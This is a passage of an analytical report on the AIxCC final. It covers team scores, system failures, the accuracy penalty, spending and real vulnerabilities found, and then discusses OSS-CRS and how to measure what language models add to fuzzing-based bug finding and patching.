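Systems could change or delete their bundles without penalty until the deadline, and only the final version counted. Atlantis therefore kept looking for new patches and reports to add to each PoV.

The teams mostly used links their systems had already established. All seven systems bundled patches with the PoVs that had prompted them, which required no further analysis. RoboDuck also linked patches it had written without a PoV to any matching PoV it found later. BugBuster and Lacrosse left reports out of their bundles.

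| Items linked | Bundles | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PoV and patch | 85 | 79 |
| PoV and report | 1 | 1 |
| Patch and report | 3 | 1 |
| PoV, patch and report | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 99 | 91 |

Of the eight incorrect bundles, five came from FuzzingBrain, two from RoboDuck and one from Atlantis. Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the eight linked items that did not belong together. The other seven failed because the patch was bad. FuzzingBrain's Java bundles lost more points than they earned, for a net score of −1.1.

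Zhang and colleagues count eight correct Atlantis bundles that included a report, although Atlantis judged only six reports correctly. Two of the bundles may have reused a report from another bundle.

Across all seven teams, linking evidence in bundles earned about 317 points, while judging SARIF reports earned about 36. Atlantis earned 136 points from bundles, more than a third of its total score, and AIxCC gave Team Atlanta the title "Bundle Baron" for the most scoring bundles. Bundle points depended mainly on the quality of the patches, since a bad patch could make a bundle's value negative.

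## The final scores and what decided them

Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than Trail of Bits. The table shows the breakdown of scores published by Zhang and colleagues, with the accuracy penalty applied.

| System | PoVs | Patches | SARIF reports | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
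| RoboDuck (Theori) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Atlantis led Buttercup by 173 points, of which 141 came from patches and bundles. The ranking closely follows the number of accurate patches, with only Buttercup (19) and RoboDuck (20) out of order. It follows PoV points less closely, since BugBuster earned the second most but finished sixth.

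Speed made little difference. Atlantis's 43 accurate PoVs would have earned 86 points if it had submitted them immediately. According to the scoreboard in Carney's slides, they earned 79.7 before the penalty, or 93% of the 86 possible. FuzzingBrain was the fastest, with 98% for PoVs, but it gained only about three points more than it would have at Atlantis's pace. Among the top five systems, the lowest share of possible points for either PoVs or patches was 82%.

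### The joint result

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 injected vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 22 of 59 (37%) and 15 (25%) in the semifinal.

Most of the increase in patches came from finding more vulnerabilities. Teams produced 68% as many patches as finds in the semifinal and 80% as many in the final. At the semifinal's rate, the 54 vulnerabilities found in the final would have led to about 37 patches, only six fewer than the actual total.

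Conditions were also easier in the final. lkmidas (2025), a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls in the blog post *Two-year Recap* that the semifinal allowed about four hours per project and budgets hundreds of times smaller than the final's. The final also included many flaws that were easy to find. The jump from 37% to 86% therefore doesn't measure how much the software improved in a year.

The finalists' results, combined with those of the fuzzing experiment, imply that the systems in the final found 36 to 38 of the 40 C vulnerabilities (at least 90%) and 16 to 18 of the 23 Java ones (at most 78%). DARPA describes the success rates in the two languages as similar, though these figures are less even. They are still a big change from the semifinal, where DARPA counted 11 patches in C and only four in Java.

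DARPA reported that systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. That figure is hard to reconcile with the scores. Accurate patches earned 90% of their full value on average, so about a fifth of the time limit must have passed before they were submitted. That is more than an hour even in a six-hour delta scan. DARPA may have measured from a later point, such as when a system found the PoV.

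### The systems that stopped

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the gap in the scores. Their main evidence is the timing of each system's points. Atlantis scored in all seven batches of tasks. Buttercup's score levelled off after the third batch and RoboDuck's after the fourth, while Lacrosse scored only in the early batches.

The later tasks are unlikely to have been simply too hard for these systems, because the easy flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd all came in the third batch or later. A system had to keep running to score points for them.

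The causes of the failures are less certain than the failures themselves.

| System | Failure | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Buttercup | Stopped scoring after the third batch, possibly because Wireshark filled its disks | Hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues |
| RoboDuck | Stopped scoring after the fourth batch, possibly for the same reason | Hypothesis; the logs also show unfinished clean-up |
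| Lacrosse | The central scheduler ran out of memory and did not recover | The team's post-mortem |
| BugBuster | A bug in the submission software cost it most of its patch points | The team's open letter |
| Artiphishell | Several faults, including a wrongly configured model budget | The team's post-mortem |
| Atlantis | Did no useful work on the POI tasks | The team's analysis confirms the failure; the cause is unclear |

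Wireshark is a plausible reason that Buttercup stopped scoring. It arrived in the third batch, and its terabyte of compiled harnesses could crash a system that didn't manage its disks carefully. The timing fits RoboDuck less well, since it kept scoring for another batch. But RoboDuck's logs show language models still working on a project from the first batch during the third. If RoboDuck wasn't removing old projects, its disks could have filled up gradually.

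The computing bills are also consistent with a stall, because a stalled system starts few new machines. Buttercup, RoboDuck and Lacrosse spent between $7,100 and $20,300 on computing, while the other four systems spent between $38,700 and $73,900. But Buttercup and RoboDuck may also have been cheaper by design, so low bills don't prove a stall.

Lacrosse's central scheduler was a single point of failure. As lkmidas understood it from an interview with the team, the worker machines communicated only with the scheduler. When it crashed, they had no other source of tasks.

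BugBuster's bug probably lowered the team's finish by several places. If BugBuster had earned patch and bundle points in the same proportion to its PoV points as Artiphishell did, it would have scored about 197 and finished fourth. With Buttercup's proportion, it would have scored about 302 and finished second.

42-b3yond-6ug had made stability its first priority after build errors left its system with no points on some semifinal projects. According to lkmidas, the team then added two components because of the final rules on duplicates, one to test patches against other crashes and one to choose which patches to submit. The team finished them very close to the deadline, and testing them was "a nightmare." The bug may have been in one of these components, but lkmidas wrote before the results were known and doesn't identify it.

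Atlantis won despite failing on the two POI tasks, which contained seven injected vulnerabilities worth up to 84 points, not counting SARIF reports. During these tasks it sent only heartbeat signals, which confirm that a program is running but not that it is doing anything useful.

Atlantis skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid patching harnesses. A few hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed in a test that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, which would have made Atlantis skip every file in them. The final's projects turned out not to have such names. If they had, and the team had missed the problem, Atlantis would have lost its patches and nearly all its bundles, leaving it with about 86 points and probably in sixth place.

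Some of these faults were hard to find in short tests because disks and memory fill up over days. lkmidas reports that 42-b3yond-6ug rarely ran long tests of BugBuster, because adding features usually meant restarting the test. In the first rehearsal, BugBuster's main fuzzers stopped halfway because their seed collection had grown so large that compressing it took too long.

The systemd task offered many points for dependable but unremarkable work. AIxCC lists a combined 98.3 points for the seven teams on this task, less than a third of the 336 that seven perfect systems would have earned from four vulnerabilities at 12 points each. The flaws were easy to find by fuzzing, but harder to repair and tell apart.

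Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent could have finished in the top three. A rough calculation supports this, though only narrowly. A system that matched their laboratory results, finding 34 vulnerabilities and repairing half of them, and bundled the 17 patches with their PoVs could earn:

34 × 2 + 17 × 6 + 17 × 4 = 238 points

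At Atlantis's speed, it would keep about 92% of this, or 219 points, about 8 more than the 210.7 that won RoboDuck third place. Wrong patches and wrong bundles could erase that lead. But flaws that a fuzzer can find may be easier than average to repair.

### How the accuracy penalty decided second place

Before the penalty, RoboDuck was seven points ahead of Buttercup. These are the figures from Carney's scoreboard:

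| | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 52.49 | 58.12 |
| Patches | 101.21 | 110.34 |
| SARIF reports | 1.00 | 4.97 |
| Bundles | 65.29 | 53.57 |
| Total before the penalty | 219.99 | 227.00 |
| Accuracy penalty | −0.64 | −16.32 |
| Final score | 219.35 | 210.68 |

Theori's RoboDuck lost 7.2% of its points and Trail of Bits' Buttercup only 0.3%, so Theori finished 8.67 points behind. This cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between the second and third prizes. The day after the award ceremony, before DARPA had released the detailed data, Trail of Bits wrote that accuracy had probably been a determining factor in its second place, and the scoreboard supports this.

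Theori would have kept second place with a penalty of less than 7.65 points. An accuracy of 58% on every project would have been enough:

227.00 × (1 − 0.42⁴) ≈ 219.9

RoboDuck's overall accuracy was 44%. It submitted many bad patches, and 21 of its 55 PoVs were inaccurate. Most of the invalid submissions came in bursts, so its accuracy varied between projects.

The patches that Theori's RoboDuck submitted without PoVs earned points as well as risking penalties. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct ones. Given the time rules and RoboDuck's 45-minute wait, these were worth between 9 and about 17 points in total, before any bundles. The whole accuracy penalty was about 16 points, and unproven patches can have caused only some of it. RoboDuck might therefore still have finished third if it had submitted only patches with PoVs. Removing duplicate patches more thoroughly would have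 been a safer way to improve its score.

The penalty changed no other rankings. FuzzingBrain lost 13.5 points but stayed fourth, and Lacrosse lost the largest share of its score, 10.7%, though that score was very small. DARPA wrote that the winner, Team Atlanta, had the highest rate of accurate submissions, but Carney's scoreboard shows Shellphish ahead, with 94.8% to Team Atlanta's 91.3%.

### What the systems spent

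Carney gives total spending as $359,000, or 38% of the $945,000 available to the seven teams. Language models accounted for $82,000 of this, or 23%, and computing for the rest. The breakdown by Zhang and colleagues gives slightly lower totals:

| System | Computing | Models | Total | Models' share | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 28% | 3.80 |
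| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 53% | 5.54 |
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 36% | 6.63 |
| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 16% | 2.04 |
| Artiphishell | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 5% | 2.35 |
| BugBuster | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 3% | 2.64 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 8% | 1.25 |

Anthropic received about 70% of the model spending and OpenAI about 25%. Buttercup was the only system that spent more on models than on computing.

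Zhang and colleagues note that the teams' ranking by model spending nearly matches their final ranking, with only Theori and the FuzzingBrain team swapped. This doesn't show that spending more on models would have raised a team's score. BugBuster had the second-highest PoV score with a model bill of only $1,100. Artiphishell's low bill may be partly due to its misconfigured budget, and a system that crashes stops both spending on models and scoring points.

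The outages also make the last column hard to interpret. RoboDuck and Buttercup earned the most points per dollar, which Trail of Bits presented as evidence of remarkable efficiency, but both apparently stopped partway through. If they had kept running, they would have spent more and probably scored more, so the ratio could have risen or fallen. Atlantis spent $63,700 more than Buttercup and scored 173 points more, or 2.7 extra points per extra $1,000.

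### The average of $152

DARPA's best-known cost figure is an average of about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides call it the cost per "task success" and count each PoV, patch, SARIF assessment or bundle as a success. Finding and repairing one vulnerability could produce three or four successes, so the figure is not the cost of doing that.

Even on this definition, the figure is lower than the official results would suggest. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. The submission statistics that Zhang and colleagues published contain only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed:

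| Correct submissions | Number |
|---|---|
| PoVs | 203 |
| Patches | 99 |
| SARIF assessments | 38 |
| Bundles | 91 |
| Total | 431 |

That would make the average about $830. The most likely explanation is that DARPA included duplicates. If Lacrosse's more than 1,200 PoVs for one vulnerability count as successes, they make the average look much better without helping any maintainer.

Other ways of counting give higher costs:

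| What the money is divided by | Cost |
|---|---|
| Each success, as DARPA counted them | $152 |
| Each correct submission without duplicates | about $830 |
| Each system's work on one of the 53 challenges | about $970 |
| Each accurate RoboDuck patch, using only RoboDuck's spending | about $1,600 |
| Each accurate Atlantis patch, using only Atlantis's spending | about $3,300 |
| Each injected vulnerability that at least one system patched | about $8,300 |

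The last figure is high because seven systems often repaired the same vulnerability, and a software project would not normally pay for duplicate repairs. The RoboDuck and Atlantis figures are more useful to someone running a single system, though they still include the cost of everything else the system did, such as searching projects where it found nothing.

DARPA compared the $152 average with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bug bounty is a payment from a company to an outsider who reports a flaw in its software. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a real flaw that they didn't already know about. Most of the successes in DARPA's average involved flaws the organizers had planted, and many were probably repeats. A verdict on someone else's SARIF report also counted as a success, although no company would pay a bounty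 for one.

A bounty is also a price, which depends on how serious the flaw is and how much the company wants to hear about it. The $152 average covers only cloud computing and model fees, not the organizers' work or the $14 million that the seven finalists received to develop their systems. Including the $14 million would multiply the average by about 40, to roughly $6,000. That would overstate the systems' cost, because anyone can now run them without paying to develop them.

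## Real vulnerabilities found, and use since the competition

Every finalist team also found at least one real vulnerability that nobody had planted. On the day of the award ceremony, DARPA reported 18 zero-days and 11 patches for them. The maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed one of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days and 12 patches. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste gives a total of 27. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which helped report the flaws to maintainers.

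| Source | Real flaws | Projects | Patches by the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) | Not given | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Woeste | 27 | 6 named | Not given |

The three counts probably cover mostly the same flaws at different stages of checking. DARPA announced its figure only six weeks after the round began, when the organizers may still have been sorting crashes. Woeste counts issues that testers could reproduce, and Zhang and colleagues may have counted two issues with one cause as a single vulnerability. Their paper omits the details to protect users, so readers can't match the counts flaw by flaw.

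According to FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, six of the 28 vulnerabilities the team found in the final were zero-days. At least this team's total therefore includes both real and injected vulnerabilities.

The systems patched 48% of the real flaws they found (12 of 25), compared with 80% of the injected ones (43 of 54). Real flaws may have been harder to repair, or the systems that found them may have broken down before patching them. These patches worked in the competition, but maintainers may not have adopted them. Nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained, so the share the systems found is unknown.

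### Reporting the flaws

Unchecked AI bug reports now burden maintainers. Chin and colleagues note that curl, one of the projects in the final, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video toolkit, criticized Google for reporting real bugs without patches.

People checked each flaw found in AIxCC before contacting a maintainer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in OSTIF, which chose the security company Ada Logics to reproduce the crashes. The teams and Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the competition, helped with several rounds of testing. Maintainers then received a private report with the PoV, advice on the repair and, in several cases, a patch written by one of the systems. The details stayed secret until the maintainers released a fix or 90 days passed, a standard limit for such reports.

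Maintainers did not treat every reproducible crash as a vulnerability. A project's threat model defines which problems its maintainers consider security flaws. Under Apache POI's threat model, users should expect any type of exception when the library processes a document. A PoV that only causes an exception therefore does not demonstrate a security flaw in POI, although exceptions could score in the final.

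OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27 issues, and some projects had fixed others before receiving the reports. Woeste thinks this was probably because the AIxCC teams had given the projects their fuzzing harnesses before the checks were complete, and fuzzing with these harnesses found the same bugs. She doesn't report how many of the issues maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. Her list of six affected projects omits POI, so it may cover only projects where a finding counted as a vulnerability. She suggests that future systems check findings against a project's documentation before reporting them.

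### Three published cases

Kim and colleagues describe several zero-days that Team Atlanta found, including two in the database SQLite for which they also give a repair. In one, the full-text search code read from a list of settings without checking its length, so it could read past the end and crash. Atlantis took about 15 minutes to write and test a patch that checks the length and returns an error. This is probably the real SQLite bug from the 2024 semifinal, and so not one of the 25, since SQLite was not among the final's projects.

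The other SQLite flaw, in an extension for storing data, was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The code kept a pointer to some data and cleared it only in certain cases. Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this to learn memory addresses, which can help in a further attack. Their repair moves one line so that the code always clears the pointer.

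The third case concerns Apache Commons Compress, one of the projects in the final. A malformed archive could make the decompression code loop until it tried to write outside an array. Java checks array positions, so the program stops with an exception instead of corrupting memory.

Kim and colleagues don't say which component found these flaws, why earlier fuzzing had missed them, or whether the maintainers adopted the repairs. Earlier fuzzing may have missed the SQLite flaws because random changes rarely produce valid database commands that use a particular feature. The existing harnesses may also never have reached the storage extension.

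### Why the released systems were hard to use

Four teams released their systems on the day of the award ceremony, and DARPA has since announced that all seven are available under approved open-source licences. But more than six months later, Chin and colleagues, most of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, found the systems largely unusable by anyone outside the teams that built them.

One reason was that the systems depended on the competition's Azure set-up, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage, and it requested more machines from Azure as it ran. Zhang and colleagues point out that the competition allowed hundreds of dollars per project, while an individual developer needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

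It was also hard to separate a system's components. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patcher, a researcher who wanted to combine them would have had to rebuild one of them inside the other system. This made it hard to test how much each technique contributed.

Each team had also written its own software for routine jobs such as limiting model costs, rebuilding a patched project and rerunning PoVs. If a model provider changes its interface, each team has to update its own version.

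Some teams have since made their systems less dependent on the cloud. Chin and colleagues list standalone versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain and a guide to running Artiphishell locally. They found nothing comparable for Atlantis, BugBuster or Lacrosse.

### How OSS-CRS separates the parts

In March 2026, Chin and colleagues published OSS-CRS, a framework that provides these routine services so each system only has to supply its methods for finding or repairing bugs. It runs on an ordinary computer and accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, which more than 1,000 projects use.

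OSS-CRS works in three phases:

1. It builds the bug-finding or patching tools, which the user can keep for later projects.
2. It compiles the project in whatever ways those tools require.
3. It runs the tools and collects their PoVs and patches.

The user writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and gives each a share of the processor cores and memory, along with a model budget in dollars. As in Atlantis, LiteLLM enforces the model budgets.

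The systems exchange seeds, PoVs, patches and suspected bugs as files. Suppose a user runs Atlantis-C and a patcher based on Claude Code on the ticket library from the earlier example. Atlantis-C finds a crashing ticket with a 70-letter name and saves it in its output folder. OSS-CRS copies the ticket to a shared folder, where the patcher reads it. After writing a patch, the patcher calls standard functions that rebuild the library, rerun the ticket and run the project's tests.

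Neither program has to communicate with the other, so either can keep working if the other crashes. A user can also replace the patcher without changing Atlantis-C. But like Lacrosse in the final, OSS-CRS removes a file only if it is identical to another, so the patcher could still receive hundreds of different files that trigger the same flaw. Chin and colleagues suggest that a later version could group crashes by stack trace.

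Moving the three bug-finding modules of Atlantis to OSS-CRS took about eight person-days in total. The researchers kept the main fuzzers and agents but dropped concolic execution, the backup fuzzers in Atlantis-C and its rotation of harnesses. Losing concolic execution probably mattered little, since it produced only two of the 118 verified PoVs in the final.

### Ten bugs on one machine

Chin and colleagues tested the ported version of Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects with between 3,000 and 1.96 million lines of code. Each project received a language-model budget of $50 and 16 processor cores for up to 24 hours. This gave each project at most 384 core-hours, about 2% of the 18,000 that Team Atlanta had planned for each project in the final.

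The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, most of them memory errors in C. Three were of high severity. When the paper was written, maintainers had fixed three bugs and confirmed one, and the researchers were waiting for a response on the other six. The researchers reviewed every machine-written patch before sending it to the maintainers.

The test shows that Atlantis can find real bugs without a large cloud budget, but it doesn't show how much the language models contributed. OSS-CRS includes a plain fuzzer, but Chin and colleagues report no comparison with it on the same projects. Some of the eight projects had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, so easy bugs may have remained. The researchers haven't yet measured whether several systems running together find more bugs than one system alone.

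Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* on 2 April that OpenSSF would host OSS-CRS. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for 20 April, the developers had integrated the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems. They planned to deploy them to find and patch bugs in real-world software, but first wanted better ways to sort crashes and remove duplicates. Work on running OSS-CRS on remote machines was waiting for an Azure account.

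OSS-CRS also needs at least one fuzzing harness for each project. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for June, developers proposed adding systems that write missing harnesses and pass them to the bug-finders. Their first example of such a system uses Claude Code.

### The integration prizes and later finds

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for finalists who applied their systems to software that matters to critical infrastructure. Axios reported that teams would receive the money in steps as they showed results. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA capped the prizes at $200,000 per team, with a limit of $10,000 per team for any one project.

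By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million, which is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. Either DARPA paid per vulnerability in practice, or several teams earned the maximum on the same projects.

Several teams' results since the competition are also public. Team Atlanta's 25 finds probably include the 10 from the OSS-CRS test, and some finds in the table may also be among the 83, so adding the totals would probably count some finds twice.

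| Team | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Confirmed or fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Maintainers had fixed 58% of FuzzingBrain's finds and 36% of Team Atlanta's. The others are not necessarily false alarms, because a maintainer may take months to respond. The figures don't show how many of the fixes used a patch written by one of the systems, since a maintainer may have written a new patch after reading the report. The rate at which maintainers accept machine-written patches is therefore unknown, although it is probably the most useful measure of the systems' repair work.

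### Who runs the systems

In these examples, the teams that built the systems also ran them. Neither Woeste nor Cybersecurity Dive reports how many maintainers run the released systems on their own software. OpenSSF now hosts FuzzingBrain as well as OSS-CRS, and has accepted a third tool. However, hosting a project doesn't show that anyone outside its team uses it.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems. Carney told reporters that the organizers had held regular meetings with more than 40 government agencies, but Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organizations, according to its researcher Tyler Nighswander. He told Cybersecurity Dive that some organizations don't understand how the systems would work in their environment, some consider their own security staff sufficient, and some are interested but can't get permission.

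Theori now sells a system called Xint, which has found vulnerabilities in Redis, Python, Linux and Postgres. These discoveries show that the team's work has had practical results, but they don't show that outsiders use the RoboDuck code it released.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the biggest success with infrastructure so far is a project by Trail of Bits and the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says it has led to many fixes. But the software in such devices usually comes as compiled binaries, so the company built an entirely new system for the project instead of using Buttercup.

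## What a test of the language model alone would miss

A language model combined with other tools can sometimes find or repair a flaw that neither the model nor the tools could alone. In such cases, a test that gives the model some code and grades its answer understates what people can do with it. The AIxCC final did not fully test this claim. Every finalist combined models with fuzzing, but the organizers designed the final to choose a winner, and it lacked some of the comparisons that a proper test would need.

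### Measuring the gain

The gain from combining a model with tools is the set of tasks that only the combination solves:

gain = S \ (M ∪ T)

S is the set of tasks the whole system solves, M is the set the model solves on its own, and T is the set the tools solve on their own. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and \ removes the second set's members from the first.

Suppose the ticket library from the earlier example has ten planted flaws:

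| Flaws | Tools alone | Model alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Solved | – | Solved |
| 4 | Solved | Solved | – |
| 5 and 6 | – | Solved | Solved |
| 7 and 8 | – | – | Solved |
| 9 and 10 | – | – | – |
| Total solved | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The system solves seven flaws and the model alone solves three, but combining the model with a fuzzer adds only two flaws to those they would have found separately. A fuzzer alone would have found flaws 1 to 3, and the model alone would have found flaws 5 and 6.

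Finding flaws 7 and 8 takes both the model and the fuzzer. Flaw 7, for instance, might appear only when a ticket has a correct checksum and an odd mixture of discount codes. The fuzzer can try thousands of mixtures a second, but the library rejects the tickets because their checksums are wrong. The model can't tell from the code which mixture will fail, but it can write a script that computes the checksum. If the fuzzer runs that script on each mixture, it can find the flaw.

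The system misses flaw 4, which the tools and the model would each find alone, perhaps because it wrongly marks the crash as a duplicate. Totals don't show such losses. The model and the tools solve six flaws between them and the system solves seven, but that difference of one comes from gaining two flaws and losing flaw 4.

### Where the model ends and the tools begin

The size of the gain from adding tools depends on what counts as the model alone. A test of the model alone still needs a harness and a sanitizer to grade a PoV, but it can run the input once without showing the model the result. If the model sees the result and uses it to try again, it is no longer working without tools.

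In at least one well-known case, a model has worked without such help. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a use-after-free flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code with OpenAI's o3 model, using no tools or agent software. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, the model read about 12,000 lines of code. The flaw involved two threads running at once, and the kernel's developers have since fixed it.

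Even here, Heelan chose the code, and someone had to check that the flaw was real. In AIxCC, a description like o3's would have earned no points without a PoV or a patch.

Heelan had also tested models on a flaw he already knew about. Beebom reports that o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. A test with one attempt would therefore usually record a failure for o3. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is:

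1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

Twenty runs might also produce many false reports, so repeated runs only help someone who can pick out the true one. A sanitizer can identify the true report for many memory errors. The combined system then solves a task that the model usually fails, although the model is no more capable than before and the sanitizer has found nothing by itself. Flaws that depend on the timing of two threads are harder to confirm with a sanitizer, because the same input may not crash the program every time.

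A coding agent such as Claude Code is more than a model alone. It can compile a program, run the harness and read the error, and it could also start a fuzzer. If a study uses such an agent as its "model alone", M already includes much of the benefit of tools, so the gain looks smaller.

### What the final can establish

The seven teams had access to the same commercial models, yet their scores ranged from 9.6 to 392.8, so access to good models didn't determine the result. But the spread doesn't measure how much fuzzing and program analysis added, because the systems also differed in reliability, strategy and spending, and the teams didn't all choose the same models.

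Zhang and colleagues point out that a high score is more informative than a low one, because a system that scored well must have had techniques that worked, while a low score may only reflect an outage. RoboDuck came third overall, but its total doesn't show that it earned more points for Java PoVs than any other system (31.6, which was 4.6 more than Atlantis).

The fuzzing experiment provides better evidence. The finalists found 22 injected vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing missed, which gives an estimate of S \ T. No model searched for bugs on its own in the experiment, so M is unknown. If a model alone could have found k of the 22, the gain would be 22 − k, anywhere from 0 to 22. S here also combines the results of seven systems, none of which found more than 16 of the 22.

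A language model alone could plausibly have solved some of the challenges. In a delta scan with a short code change and a simple input format, the model's first script might have worked. Other challenges probably required feedback. In Theori's published FreeRDP attempt, for example, fuzzing and the agent's first input both failed, but the agent succeeded with a debugger. Theori chose which attempt to publish, so it may not be typical.

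The patching experiments measure only how well agents repair a flaw that someone else has found and proved, because the laboratory agents received the organizers' proof of vulnerability (PoV) and could test their patches against it.

Sheng and colleagues created a public leaderboard that compares leading models on finding and patching vulnerabilities, using tasks from the AIxCC dataset. Giving every model the same tasks helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the team, which the final could not do. But the ranking doesn't measure how much combining a model with tools improves results. Measuring that would also require testing the tools without a model, and each model without tools, on the same tasks. If the models run inside shared software, their ranking partly reflects how well each one suits that software.

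### Three systems with the same models

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a test of three bug-finding systems on 39 known flaws from AIxCC full scans. Each system ran once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four times with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model that anyone can download. The researchers averaged the DeepSeek results. For each challenge, a system had four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 for model use.

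One of the three was Claude Code, which reads the code and can also run programs. Another was the version of Atlantis that its team had moved to OSS-CRS. Atlantis is built around fuzzing, with models supplying seeds and targets. The third, the researchers' own Code-Augur, is built around an agent and uses a fuzzer to test the agent's assumptions about the code.

Suppose the agent reads the step in the ticket library that copies the passenger's name and wrongly concludes that it is safe, because it thinks another function limits names to 64 letters. An ordinary agent would move on, and nothing would test this belief. Code-Augur's agent writes the belief into the program as an assertion, a check that stops the program if a name longer than 64 letters reaches the copying step.

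A fuzzer then tries to violate the assertion. The system can count inputs that get closer to the limit as progress, such as a ticket with a 60-letter name, even if they run no new code. If the fuzzer succeeds, the agent determines whether the program has a flaw or the assertion misdescribes the program. If the assertion is wrong, the agent corrects it and continues.

| | Claude Code | Atlantis | Code-Augur |
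|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws found with Claude, out of 39 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Known flaws found with DeepSeek, out of 39 | 29 | 21 | 29 |
| Additional flaws found with Claude | 12 | 11 | 26 |
| Additional flaws found with DeepSeek | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| Average cost per audit with Claude | $16.04 | $73.90 | $45.41 |

The costs are averages that include a second set of tests.

Code-Augur's extra components made almost no difference in finding the known flaws. Fourteen of the 39 were in Nginx challenges that were already public, so the models might have been trained on them. Of the other 25, Claude Code and Code-Augur each found 23 when using Claude. Code-Augur found a systemd flaw that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code found a dav1d flaw that Code-Augur missed.

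This part of the test was probably too easy to show much of a gain, since a score of 23 out of 25 leaves little room for improvement. Fifteen of the 25 flaws were in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, where the organizers had planted mostly easy ones.

The additional flaws were ones that the researchers had not listed as known, and here Code-Augur found more than twice as many as Claude Code. Luo and colleagues sorted all 59 of its finds with Claude by what led to them directly:

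| What led to the find | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The agent read the code | 29 |
| The fuzzer violated an assertion | 21 |
| The fuzzer caused an ordinary crash | 9 |

The 21 flaws in the middle row are the best candidates for a gain from combining methods, because the agent had first judged that code to be safe. Claude Code may also have found some of them, though. The agent found the 29 in the top row just by reading the code.

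The size of Code-Augur's lead is uncertain for three reasons. The researchers were testing their own system. They counted crashes as separate flaws if the top three entries in the stack traces differed, so one flaw could be counted more than once. Code-Augur also spent nearly three times as much as Claude Code, which might have found more flaws if it had spent the same amount on further runs.

Atlantis had a different handicap. Its team had designed it for thousands of processor cores per project, and it had 12.

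A second benchmark used 24 real flaws that became public between February and April 2026. With Claude, Code-Augur reproduced 8 of the 24, and Claude Code reproduced 10. Atlantis, which failed to run on two of the projects, reproduced 9 of 22. As in the first benchmark, Code-Augur led only in flaws outside the known set, finding 50 compared with 26 for Claude Code and 20 for Atlantis.

Claude Code can run programs, so neither benchmark tests a model without tools. The study measures what a fuzzer and a particular way of using it add to an agent that already has general tools.

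### What an ablation would need

To measure the gain properly, researchers would have to run at least four set-ups on the same flaws:

- the conventional tools without a model
- the model without tools or feedback
- an agent with general tools, such as a command line
- the whole system.

They would also need versions of the whole system with individual components removed. Every set-up would have to use the same version of the model and start from the repository instead of a ready-made PoV. The costs of Code-Augur and Claude Code show that equal spending limits aren't enough, so cheaper set-ups should get extra attempts until spending is equal. Each set-up would also need several runs.

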